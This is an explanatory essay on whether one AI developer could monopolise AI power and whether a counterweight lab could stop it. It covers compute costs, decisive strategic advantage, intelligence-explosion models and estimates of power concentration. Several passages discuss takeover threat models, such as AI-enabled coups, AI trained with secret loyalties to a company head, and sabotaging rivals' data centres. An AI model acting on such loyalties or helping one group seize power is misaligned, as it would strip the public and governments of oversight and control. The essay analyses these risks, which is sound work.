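# Whether one developer could monopolise AI power, and whether a counterweight lab could prevent it

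## The question and the background it needs

A counterweight lab is an artificial intelligence (AI) developer that people found or support to stop another developer from having far better AI than everyone else. Its supporters fear that one company could get so far ahead that no competitor, court or government could restrain it. Whether this could happen is a separate question from whether another lab would prevent it, and the second is harder to answer.

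On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Altman thought that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would therefore be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The exchange is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of the founders' correspondence. Altman proposed a non-profit through which the technology would belong to the world, and OpenAI opened that December.

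Taken literally, the May email is a request for a different winner, not yet for a counterweight. A month later, Altman described a "distributed version of the future" as the safest one. In March 2016, Greg Brockman, another founder, gave the reasoning in testable form: if many AI agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check.

### What goes into a frontier model

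The frontier means the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time, released or not. Today these are very large neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values called parameters or weights. Developers set these values by training the network. They have it predict enormous amounts of text, adjusting the weights slightly to reduce its errors, and then have it practise on tasks whose results a computer can check. Training requires computing power, data, good methods (algorithms) and people who know how to combine them.

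Computing power, or compute, costs the most. It is usually measured in hours of use of the H100, a chip from Nvidia. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Musk's company xAI, took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, or about two dollars per chip-hour. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's estimates up to July 2026, and the most expensive known run is still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. Developers disclose little about their newest models, so the true record may well be higher. The compute used in frontier training runs grows about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

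Staying at the frontier costs much more than one training run, though. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that about a tenth of this went to the final runs behind released models. The rest paid for trial runs, machine-written training data and models that were never released.

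Spending has grown since. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, reported $8.95 billion of compute and infrastructure spending for the first half of 2026 in its IPO prospectus. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.9 billion of this went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for the whole year, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

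A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front. A newcomer can rent instead of building, but the owners want long commitments. Anthropic's contracts, for example, total roughly $800 billion over the decade to 2036.

AI developers used to get their data by collecting text from the internet and books. They now also buy data made to order. The Information, a technology news outlet, describes startups that hire doctors, lawyers and software engineers, and that build imitations of programs such as Excel for AI systems to practise in. According to Epoch AI, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on such practice environments in the following year. Although this was only a discussion, it suggests that these environments can be a large expense, though still a small one compared with compute.

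Epoch AI's *AI software progress* uses "algorithmic progress" to mean better algorithms that let a developer reach the same ability with less computation. Most of the cost of finding these algorithms comes from running experiments. Once somebody has found a method that works, others can adopt it at little cost. Denain and Wu mention that methods spread through publications, rumours, training on a rival's outputs (distillation), and simply knowing that something is possible.

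If followers use less compute on experiments in this way, final training runs should take up a larger share of their research compute than of the leader's. The share was 9.6 per cent at OpenAI, compared with 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, both Chinese companies. MiniMax's share is much higher than OpenAI's, as predicted, but Z.ai's is only slightly higher. Excluding MiniMax's Hailuo video models also lowers its share to about 12 per cent, though that adjustment somewhat understates the share. Three companies are too small a sample to establish whether the prediction holds.

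Skilled staff are the hardest input to price. For models of the GPT-4 generation, Epoch AI found that research staff made up 29 to 49 per cent of development costs. That share has probably fallen as compute bills have grown, but this can't be confirmed from the public accounts. Anthropic's operating expenses for 2025 were $12.65 billion, of which $7.33 billion went on compute and infrastructure, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. The remaining $5.3 billion covers staff, marketing and everything else. Competition for top researchers is fierce. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, hand-delivered soup to some of them along with enormous pay offers.

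### Who builds frontier models now

In the spring of 2026, Second Thoughts counted only five companies that had been able to spend the billions of dollars a leading model requires (*From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*). Epoch AI estimates the compute of the same five companies.

| Developer | Models | Compute in use, end of 2025 (H100 equivalents, with 90% interval) | Source of the hardware |
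|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and others |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | Parent company, Google |
| Anthropic | Claude | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | Rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceXAI and others |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Muse | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | Parent company, Meta, which also rents |
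| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Grok | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | Own data centres, partly let to Anthropic and Google |

Compute does not determine which developer is ahead. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into one score, and its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Google third in mid-November. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60.

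Three weeks earlier, when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the current version of the index, no model led on every test. Meta's best model came first on one of the nine, and so did Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI, although it was 12 points behind the leader overall. In the spring, Second Thoughts had judged that spending was not bringing Google, Meta and xAI success, but it warned against counting Google out. By mid-November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was only five points behind the leader.

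These scores cover models that outsiders can test. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic kept its strongest model, Claude Mythos, for its own engineers and for cybersecurity work, so a public ranking can understate or hide a lead.

AI developers get their money from customers and investors, and some of the investors are also rivals. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* explains that Amazon and Google hold stakes in Anthropic, sell it compute, resell Claude and compete with it.

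There are enough chips for a sixth lab, at least for now. Epoch AI thinks the five labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But Anthropic and OpenAI have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole. If their combined share started at a fifth and grew by a third every year, it would reach about four-fifths within five years. Epoch AI offers this as a naive illustration, and chip production may not allow it.

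### What "open" can mean

Altman's non-profit was to be open, and people use that word for several things that differ a good deal in what they give away.

A lab can publish its science in papers that describe how it built a model. A reader with enough compute can then try to build another. According to Second Thoughts, the leading American labs now rarely do this, while Chinese developers still publish many of their advances. A lab can also publish the code that trains or runs a model, which saves other engineers some work, but they still have to find the data and pay for the training.

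Open weights go much further. The developer publishes the trained parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and alter it, including by training away its safeguards. The recipient avoids the whole cost of training, and the developer cannot take the copies back. However, a model can be counted as open-weights before its weights are published. In late October 2026 Artificial Analysis counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best open-weights model, with 46 points, although Moonshot had not yet published the weights. The best models whose weights people could download, from DeepSeek and Z.ai, scored 32, against 58 for the leader at the time.

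Developers can also sell access to their models. OpenAI charges $8 for every million tokens (small units of text) that a customer feeds into GPT-6.2 Astra and $40 for every million it produces. The customer can use the model but gets nothing else. OpenAI has not disclosed even the number of parameters in its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. The developer can also choose its customers: OpenAI offers its GPT-6 Cyber model only to security firms and others it has approved. Paid access can give many people very good AI, but they all depend on the developer's continued permission, a dependence that open weights remove.

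OpenAI's founders used "open" in yet another sense, one that doesn't require a lab to publish anything. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, who led the lab's research, wrote to the other founders that "Open" meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it exists, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk agreed.

### The argument in six premises

The case for a counterweight lab, in the form its founders hoped for, needs all of the following to be true.

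1. One developer could gain a decisive lead in AI, large enough to let it dominate everyone else.
2. The lead would not close by itself before its holder could use it.
3. A comparable rival, or the wide release of comparable AI, would restrain the leader.
4. An open non-profit can get close to the frontier and stay close enough to matter.
5. The non-profit would keep its purpose once it succeeded.
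6. The benefit exceeds the added danger from racing and misuse.

None of the six premises follows from the others, so the proposal can fail at any one of them. Someone who gave each premise an 80 per cent chance of being true, and treated the six chances as unrelated, should give all six together about a 26 per cent chance. If premise 1 or 2 is false, the lab is unnecessary, but if premise 6 is false, the lab makes the world worse off.

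Support for the first two premises comes mostly from the prospect of AI that does AI research. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* describes how the first project to automate this research might set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems, and pull away from rivals who automate it later. Hadshar also allows that the explosion might stall and those rivals could catch up. Anthropic appears to take the prospect seriously in its business planning. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads the prospectus as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves this kind of self-improvement. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so this is better evidence of what Anthropic is planning for than of what will happen.

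Premise 3, Brockman's thought about agents of similar ability, is less obvious than it looks. In Hadshar's fictional scenario, the leader's competitors start their own intelligence explosions within months. Power still ends up in very few hands, because the American government, afraid of China, merges the country's AI projects under one council and the leading company gradually comes to steer it. The scenario is a coherent case in which close rivals fail to prevent power from concentrating, though it proves nothing about how likely that is.

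The amount of money a lab needs bears on both premise 4 and premise 5. In November 2015 Musk wanted OpenAI to announce $1 billion of funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. Anthropic now spends nearly $10 billion on compute in a single quarter. Altman wrote in his draft of the launch announcement that OpenAI could focus on the good of humanity because it had no financial obligations. A lab that has to raise tens of billions of dollars will find it hard to avoid such obligations.

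The founders heard the objection behind premise 6 within a month of the launch, when a correspondent warned Musk that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger to the world. Sutskever restated the worry fairly. If AI goes very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then a lab that publishes everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. Sutskever answered that the lab should become less open as the technology came closer, which limits the misuse but also gives up some of the wide release that premise 3 relies on.

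Premises 2 and 4 are also in tension. Anything that would let a non-profit keep up with the leader, such as leaked methods, rented chips or training on the leader's outputs, would also help ordinary competitors, who may then close the gap without a counterweight. Barriers that shut those competitors out will probably shut out the non-profit too, unless it has money, talent or political backing that they lack. The proposal therefore depends on a gap that commercial rivals would leave open but a deliberate effort could close.

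## What it would mean for one developer to monopolise AI power

A counterweight lab might have to close a gap in sales, ability or power. Writers on AI often conflate the three, treating a company that outsells its rivals as one that nobody can restrain. Four terms help to distinguish them, and a new lab would remedy some of the dangers these terms describe better than others.

### The four terms

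Market dominance means having a large share of AI sales and the power to set prices. A company can have it without having better AI than its competitors. In early 2026, the economics blogger Noah Smith wrote in *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money and power?* that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to dominate the business of making and renting out models. Months earlier, he had wondered whether AI would become a vital industry with thin profits, like solar power or airlines.

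A capability lead is how much better one developer's best AI is than the next developer's, including unreleased systems. People often measure it as a calendar lead, the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level. This works badly when the speed of progress changes. A three-month lead means little in a slow year, but if AI systems took over AI research and progress became much faster, it could mean a large difference in ability.

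The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014). It means technological and other advantages great enough that the holder could achieve "complete world domination", whether or not the holder ever uses them. "Other advantages" can include money, allies and weapons, so the advantage need not come from AI alone. The lead required depends on the opposition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

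A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says this agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a tyranny, a dominant AI, or a set of global norms with effective enforcement. An actor with a decisive strategic advantage could create a singleton but might choose not to, and governments could also create one by treaty.

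Bostrom's terms leave open whether the outcome would be bad. Researchers who write about "power concentration" have tried to define a bad outcome. Hadshar's forum post *new 80k problem profile extreme power concentration* describes the risk as a small group of humans using AI to amass huge amounts of unchecked power over everyone else. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, sets a more exact test. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, the actor must use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. This test excludes an advantage that its holder never uses and a singleton in which most people keep a real say.

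People can also lose power without anybody gaining a monopoly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions have served human interests because they needed human workers, soldiers, taxpayers and customers, and that this reason disappears as AI replaces people in those roles. Competition contributes to this, because organisations that keep humans in charge lose out to those that don't. It could happen in a world of many equally capable labs, so a counterweight lab is no remedy for it.

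### Four cases that pull the terms apart

A company with most of the world's AI customers but models no better than its rivals' could overcharge, but it couldn't do anything with AI that its rivals could not match. Nvidia is close to this position in chips. Stead and Hobbs put its share of AI chip sales at 83 per cent by value in the first quarter of 2026, but Nvidia is not among the five companies at the frontier of AI models. Today's AI sales are also small compared with the world economy. Hadshar notes that no company earns as much as 1 per cent of world output. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was roughly 0.03 per cent of world output.

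Market dominance could become more dangerous if AI did most of the world's work. Stead and Hobbs include the case of a developer that makes its AI widely available but captures almost all of the economic benefit. They also describe a company that can dictate terms to governments and industries because they cannot do without its services. A second lab with similar models would be a good remedy here, because customers could switch to it. But any commercial competitor would work just as well, which weakens the case for founding a counterweight lab.

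If a company with modest sales kept a far stronger model for its own use, market statistics would look normal. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) thinks it plausible that, if progress is fast enough, a company with exclusive access to superintelligent AI (AI far beyond human ability) could quickly develop weapons that threatened the US military.

Claude Mythos, the model that Anthropic held back in the spring of 2026, was a mild version of this case. According to Smith, Anthropic delayed the wide release because the model was too good at hacking. Anthropic had a lead, at least in hacking, over every model the public could use, but that lead was nowhere near a decisive strategic advantage. Observers expected OpenAI to hold back its own next model too, so at least one rival was close behind. When developers withhold models like this, a counterweight lab would have to keep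 pace with models that it cannot examine.

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to rule the world. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* treats the early Cold War as a close parallel to being first with superintelligence. Pimpale extends the period of American superiority into the mid-1950s, because the Soviet Union at first lacked practical weapons and the means to deliver them. Both sides knew the American advantage would not last. Some senior officers and other hawks argued for a preventive war, but the idea went no further than a strategy exercise. Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, objected that "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets".

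Whether the United States ever had a decisive strategic advantage depends partly on whether the will to use it counts. Bostrom's definition doesn't require will, but Pimpale's requires the holder to have both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology, while continuing to develop its own. The United States fails Pimpale's test because it did not stop the Soviet Union from building the bomb. Bostrom's test is harder to apply, because a war in 1946 might well have ended short of world domination. The American arsenal was small at first, and the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory and industry to the German army. A monopoly on the most powerful weapon may therefore not be enough for a decisive advantage, and the American monopoly did not produce a singleton.

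Eisenhower's restraint is only mildly reassuring, because his reason was the number of people who would die, and AI might offer ways to win that kill far fewer. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a tentative note from the research organisation Forethought, lists disarming other military powers without bloodshed among the things a superintelligent project might be able to do, though Forethought calls the list speculative.

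Finally, if a government took over the leading lab, it would gain the lab's full capability lead. Because it already has an army, a police force and the power to tax, it would be closer to a decisive strategic advantage than the company was. Forethought points out that foreign governments could still resist by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips unless they got access to the model. If several governments ran the project together, each could oppose another that turned authoritarian, but outsiders would find the group harder to resist.

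Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also worries about takeover by one state. In a September 2026 interview quoted in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, he said he feared that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could, and that he preferred some form of joint oversight by democracies. His point holds even though he has an obvious interest in keeping Anthropic out of government hands.

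### From better AI to power over others

Dean Ball argues in *These Parchment Barriers* that political power has depended on soldiers, police, officials and taxpayers, all of whom could refuse to cooperate. (Ball runs a team at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity.) If machines did the fighting and the paperwork, and data centres produced the revenue, a ruler would need far less consent. Stead and Hobbs extend this argument to companies, whose heads currently depend on boards and senior executives.

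This explains why AI in general could concentrate power. Cotra explains why the owner of the best AI would be the one to gain it. Attackers will use AI to find flaws in software, commit fraud, spread propaganda and fight wars, and defenders will need AI of similar quality to stop them. As long as several companies offer comparable systems, a government can use one company's AI to guard against another's. If one company pulled far ahead, only its own AI would be good enough to protect anyone from it. The army and the police would then depend on a single supplier. Cotra says that if that supplier had trained its AI to obey the company's head, the result would be like a government run by foreign double agents.

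*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) lists exclusive access to powerful capabilities as one of three risk factors. The others are AI systems that are loyal only to an institution's leader, and AI systems with secret loyalties. Neither requires a capability lead, so a government or company that used a lot of ordinary AI could have either problem, and a rival lab with equally good models would not solve it.

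One objection is that better AI may not quickly bring power, because physical production takes time. Pimpale notes that a new weapon may require large amounts of energy, physical experiments and other slow, costly inputs. Armed forces then have to fit it into their existing equipment, and it may fail in the field. Secrets may leak in the meantime, so a developer could lose a lead of a few months before building anything. Superintelligent AI might speed up production as well, or its owner might rely on persuasion and money, which need few new factories. This reply is reasonable, but it assumes abilities on a scale that no AI system has yet shown.

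Nuclear deterrence is another obstacle, because a country that can strike back after an attack is very hard to conquer, however good the attacker's software is. Pimpale breaks deterrence into conditions: the victim's leaders must be able and willing to retaliate, enough of their weapons must survive, and the damage must matter to the attacker. A decisive advantage has to remove at least one of these conditions, and being better at most tasks does not do that. But deterrence protects much less against slow dependence, because no government would threaten nuclear war over a software contract.

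A company must also overcome its own government. Forethought considers a private company the least likely kind of project to become a world government. The company's government starts with far greater force, can monitor the company, and can seize control if it sees the company becoming too powerful. Pimpale's distinction between public and covert capabilities supports the same conclusion. A state can announce that it has a powerful weapon and benefit from the threat, while a company would usually have to hide one, because its government would act as soon as it found out.

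The British East India Company did rule an empire. Investor.bg's *AI компаниите се борят за властта на правителствата*, a Bulgarian account of a Bloomberg column by Gautam Mukunda, describes how the company collected taxes, ran courts and kept an army of about 260,000, roughly twice the size of Britain's. Britain took over its lands and army after the Indian uprising of 1857, but by then the company had ruled and plundered much of India for more than a century. In the 1770s, almost a quarter of the members of the House of Commons owned its shares or received payments from it. A government that depends on a company, or profits from it, may be slow to act against it.

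A state also might not stay stronger than the best AI. thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows development. Christiano mainly fears that humans would lose control of such systems, but a company that kept control of one would also have the power to overthrow the government.

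### How large a lead would be enough

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that a fairly modest lead could be enough. Kokotajlo accepts, for the sake of argument, Christiano's forecast that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, with continuous progress spread over many projects. He still sees at least a 30 per cent chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage if it chose to. Many others who accept the forecast conclude that no project will get far enough ahead to dominate.

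The argument uses the Elo system for rating chess players. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10⁻¹), or about 91 per cent, of the available points. Kokotajlo applies these ratings to the war-making ability of states, and claims that several times in the past 300 years the strongest state was at least 400 points above the entire world of thirty years earlier. One example is Germany in 1939 against the world of about 1910. At sea, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. Kokotajlo also points to colonialism, in which small, technologically advanced nations regularly beat huge empires.

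No state in this period was thirty years ahead of all the others. But if progress were 10 times faster, a three-year lead would be equivalent to a thirty-year one, and if it were 100 times faster, a lead of about four months would be enough.

A project could build such a lead without producing more innovations than the rest of the world combined. In Kokotajlo's toy model, every project can use all public innovations plus its own secret ones. Suppose the leader makes 12 secret innovations a year and its nearest rival makes 10. After five years the leader knows 10 more than the rival, and the gap keeps growing, even if everyone else together has produced hundreds.

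How far behind those 10 innovations put the rival depends on how fast the public pool grows. If the pool also grows by 10 a year, the rival gains 20 a year and is six months behind. If the pool grows by 100 a year, the rival gains 110 and is only about a month behind. So in this model, the leader has a long lead in time only if the top projects do a large share of the world's innovation in secret. The model leaves out the possibility that innovations speed up further research, which Kokotajlo expects to widen the gap.

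The essay's main scenario has an arithmetic problem. The leader's advantage narrows to six months, which Kokotajlo equates with a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. But at Kokotajlo's speed-up of 10 to 100 times, six months is equivalent to only 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead would reach the thirty-year mark only if progress were at least 60 times faster. Cotra describes the top companies as having been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. A three-month lead would need a speed-up of 120 times, which is outside Kokotajlo's range.

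The historical comparison is also loose. Kokotajlo's examples are mostly states with their own armies and territory, whereas an AI company operates in territory that a state controls. Spain's conquests in the Americas owed a great deal to local allies and epidemics as well as to better weapons. In the period Kokotajlo relies on, no power conquered all the others. Kokotajlo notes in the essay that any great power of 1910 could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not stood in the way. This supports the idea that a large enough lead brings dominance, but also the hope that rivals of similar strength can prevent it.

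Keeping innovations secret is also costly, because a company that refuses to sell its technology gives up revenue that its competitors can spend on more research. Kokotajlo answered in 2019 that a project could rely on funding from its investors or parent company for about five years, as DeepMind did while losing something like a billion dollars a year. Today's compute bills make that harder to imagine. However, a developer can earn money by selling access to a model while keeping most of its methods secret. A government could also fund the project from taxes.

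Secrets do leak, as when England tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology from spreading abroad. Kokotajlo replies that an AI project is easier to secure than a whole economy, and that even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. If AI made research many times faster without making spying much faster, a lead could last the few months or years required.

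The followers might also unite against the leader. Kokotajlo doubts that they could easily pool their research, because it depends on a few gifted people talking face to face, and says a successful coalition would itself be another project that might dominate everyone. But rivals and governments could restrain a company without sharing research, by no longer selling it chips, electricity or data-centre space, none of which it can replace quickly. Kokotajlo presented the essay as one argument among many and, after criticism from Christiano in particular, promised a much improved version. The essay is best read as a reason not to rule out a decisive advantage when progress is gradual, and its 30 per cent figure as a rough personal estimate.

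### How likely researchers think it is

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous author nonplus (2026), published in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, gives more detailed estimates. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 per cent, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. If there is a 50 per cent chance that both assumptions are true, this scenario adds only about 11 or 12 percentage points to the overall probability. The figure does not cover the separate danger of AI systems that obey no one.

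Heads of government account for most of the 23 per cent. In the two likeliest routes, either an autocracy gets ahead of democratic countries in AI, or the leader of a democracy joins forces with a top AI company. Routes led by the head of an AI company make up only about 8 of the 23 percentage points. nonplus says this is mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

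A counterweight lab would most directly affect that 8 per cent. Its existence might also make it harder for a head of government to rely on one dominant company, but only if the lab could refuse to cooperate, and a lab under the same government might have little choice.

These numbers are mostly judgement. nonplus describes them as a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and gives wide ranges. Breaking a question into parts can expose a forgotten obstacle, but the inputs are still guesses, and small differences in them can change the result a great deal. If a route to power had four steps, each with a 60 per cent chance of success given the ones before, the whole route would have a 13 per cent chance. At 50 per cent a step it would have a 6 per cent chance, and at 70 per cent a step, 24 per cent. The 8 per cent estimate is especially sensitive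 to how quickly a government would notice what a company was doing, and whether it would still be able to act.

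## How a small lead could become a decisive one

The leading AI companies have been within a few months of each other, and at today's pace a lead of a few months would not let any of them dominate the rest. Most people who fear a decisive lead therefore expect the pace to increase. If AI systems speed up AI research, the same lead in months becomes a larger lead in ability.

### The same lead at a faster pace

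In June 2026, Cotra argued that a company with a lead of a few months at "AI research parity" would have a good chance of quickly building AI vastly more powerful than any competitor's, and proposed two legal rules to prevent this. AI research parity is roughly the point at which AI systems match human researchers at AI research. Cotra adds that the outcome depends heavily on takeoff speed, or how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

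*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the computing power used to train a model grows about 4.5-fold a year, and that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together, these raise "effective compute", which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, more than tenfold a year.

Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year. A developer three months ahead then has 10^0.25, or about 1.8 times, the effective compute of its follower. If progress becomes ten times faster, a three-month lead equals 30 months of progress at the old rate, and the ratio becomes 10^2.5, or about 300. These ratios depend heavily on the starting rate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts growth at more than thirtyfold a year when it counts improvements made after the main training run, such as teaching models to use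 tools. At thirtyfold, the two ratios are 2.3 and about 4,900.

A model with 300 times the effective compute is not 300 times as able. By the same paper's estimate, GPT-4 had 100,000 to a million times as much effective training compute as GPT-2, released about four years earlier. GPT-2 was barely coherent, while GPT-4 could answer questions fluently on almost any subject. Measured in factors of ten, a 300-fold lead is a little under half the gap between those two models. Users would notice such a lead at once, but it is hard to say what a developer could do with it against a government.

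### When the gap grows and when it shrinks

The example assumes that progress jumps from one steady pace to another. A more general model lets the pace depend on how good AI already is:

dA/dt = kA^(1+b)

A is the developer's ability, measured in effective compute, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. The constant k sets the overall pace, and b determines how the pace responds to ability. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of kA^b. If b is zero, ability grows by the same percentage every year. As ability rises, that percentage increases if b is positive and decreases if b is negative.

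If a follower takes the same path a fixed time T later, the ratio of the leader's ability to the follower's depends on b. When b is zero, the ratio is always e^(kT). When b is positive, the leader's ability in the equation becomes infinite at a finite date t\*, and the ratio is (1 + T/(t\* − t))^(1/b), which grows without limit as that date approaches. When b is negative, both keep improving but the ratio shrinks towards 1.

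The table gives the leader's ability divided by the follower's, assuming the follower is three months behind and the leader's ability initially grows at a rate of tenfold a year.

| Value of b | At the start | After 6 months | After 9 months | After 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 9.7 | 65 |
| 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| −0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

With b at 0.5, the leader reaches ten times its starting pace after about nine and a half months. Its ability is then about 15 times the follower's, rather than the 300 times in the simple example, because it moved more slowly for most of the previous three months. The 300-fold ratio requires the fast pace to last for the whole length of the lead, so a short burst of rapid progress would give the leader much less.

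Nothing real becomes infinite, so growth must eventually slow. If both developers reach the same limit, the follower gets there three months after the leader and the gap closes. In this model, the leader's large advantage lasts about as long as its calendar lead. To make it permanent, the leader would have to use those months to stop the follower, for example by sabotaging its data centres or persuading a government to shut it down.

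The model also assumes that the follower repeats the leader's path at the same speed. The follower could move faster by copying the leader, or more slowly if it had less compute.

### Estimates of the returns to AI research

The sign of b depends on two opposing effects. Better AI can do more of the research, which raises b. But researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so later ones take more work, which lowers b.

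A common model in economics assumes that the rate of discovery is proportional to L^λ × A^(1−β). L is research effort, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly research gets harder as the technology improves. Here, A is the efficiency of algorithms alone, and the stock of chips is fixed. With a constant number of human researchers, b equals −β, so growth slows down. If AI systems did all the research, effort would rise with A, because more efficient algorithms would let the same chips run more AI researchers. In the simplest case, effort would rise in proportion to A and b would equal λ − β, which is positive when the ratio λ/β, known as the returns to research, is above 1.

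*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a 2024 estimate by Erdil and colleagues, who found returns of about 1.25 for several kinds of software, including computer vision and computer chess. This is above 1, but the implied acceleration could be slow. *GATE* matches the estimate by setting λ to 0.4 and β to 0.32. With those values b would be only 0.08, so algorithms would have to become about 5,800 times more efficient before the growth rate doubled. *GATE* also treats β as uncertain by roughly a factor of ten, which is more than enough to change the sign of b.

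Google DeepMind reviewed the same research in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) and found it inconclusive, but judged a positive b plausible enough to prepare for. The paper also cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20 per cent chance of explosive growth two years after machines reach roughly human-level intelligence.

These estimates of returns may be too high if AI researchers multiply faster than the stock of chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that the estimates come from years when software and computing power improved together, so some of the apparent gain from better ideas may have come from more chips. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when developers train with a lot of compute but fairly small ones when they use little.

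Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily extra research labour can replace extra compute. In its basic model, the two are strong substitutes, so a large number of AI researchers could make rapid progress on existing chips. After accounting for the growing size of frontier experiments, the model leaves almost no room for substitution. In that case, a million AI researchers without more chips would mostly wait for their experiments to run. They might find ways around the shortage, such as drawing better conclusions from small experiments, but the available data are not enough to determine how much this would help.

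In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate the strength of the whole loop. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI calculates from many tests. Raising a model's score by one point takes roughly 15 per cent better algorithms. Algorithms have been improving about threefold a year and research effort has been growing at about the same rate, so they assume that 15 per cent better algorithms require about 15 per cent more effective research effort. For the loop to sustain itself without additional chips or people, each one-point gain must therefore make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate that the actual productivity gain has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, though they think it has been rising. That is about 60 per cent of what the loop needs, so b is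 negative.

This calculation is rough, and different inputs could easily reverse the result. The 9 per cent comes from engineers' reports of their own productivity. Cunningham and colleagues also list estimates of frontier algorithmic progress that range from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year. If the true figure is tenfold and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and the loop already sustains itself. But research effort may have grown faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

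### Limits that could end an acceleration

A positive b may not stay positive. Cunningham and colleagues describe an AI that improves only one of two training steps, each using half the compute. Even if the AI reduced the compute needed for its step to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. Some steps are also near a physical limit. For example, a program that already gets half of the possible work out of a chip can at most double its speed. Progress might then come in spurts, each ending at a step that AI has not yet learned to improve.

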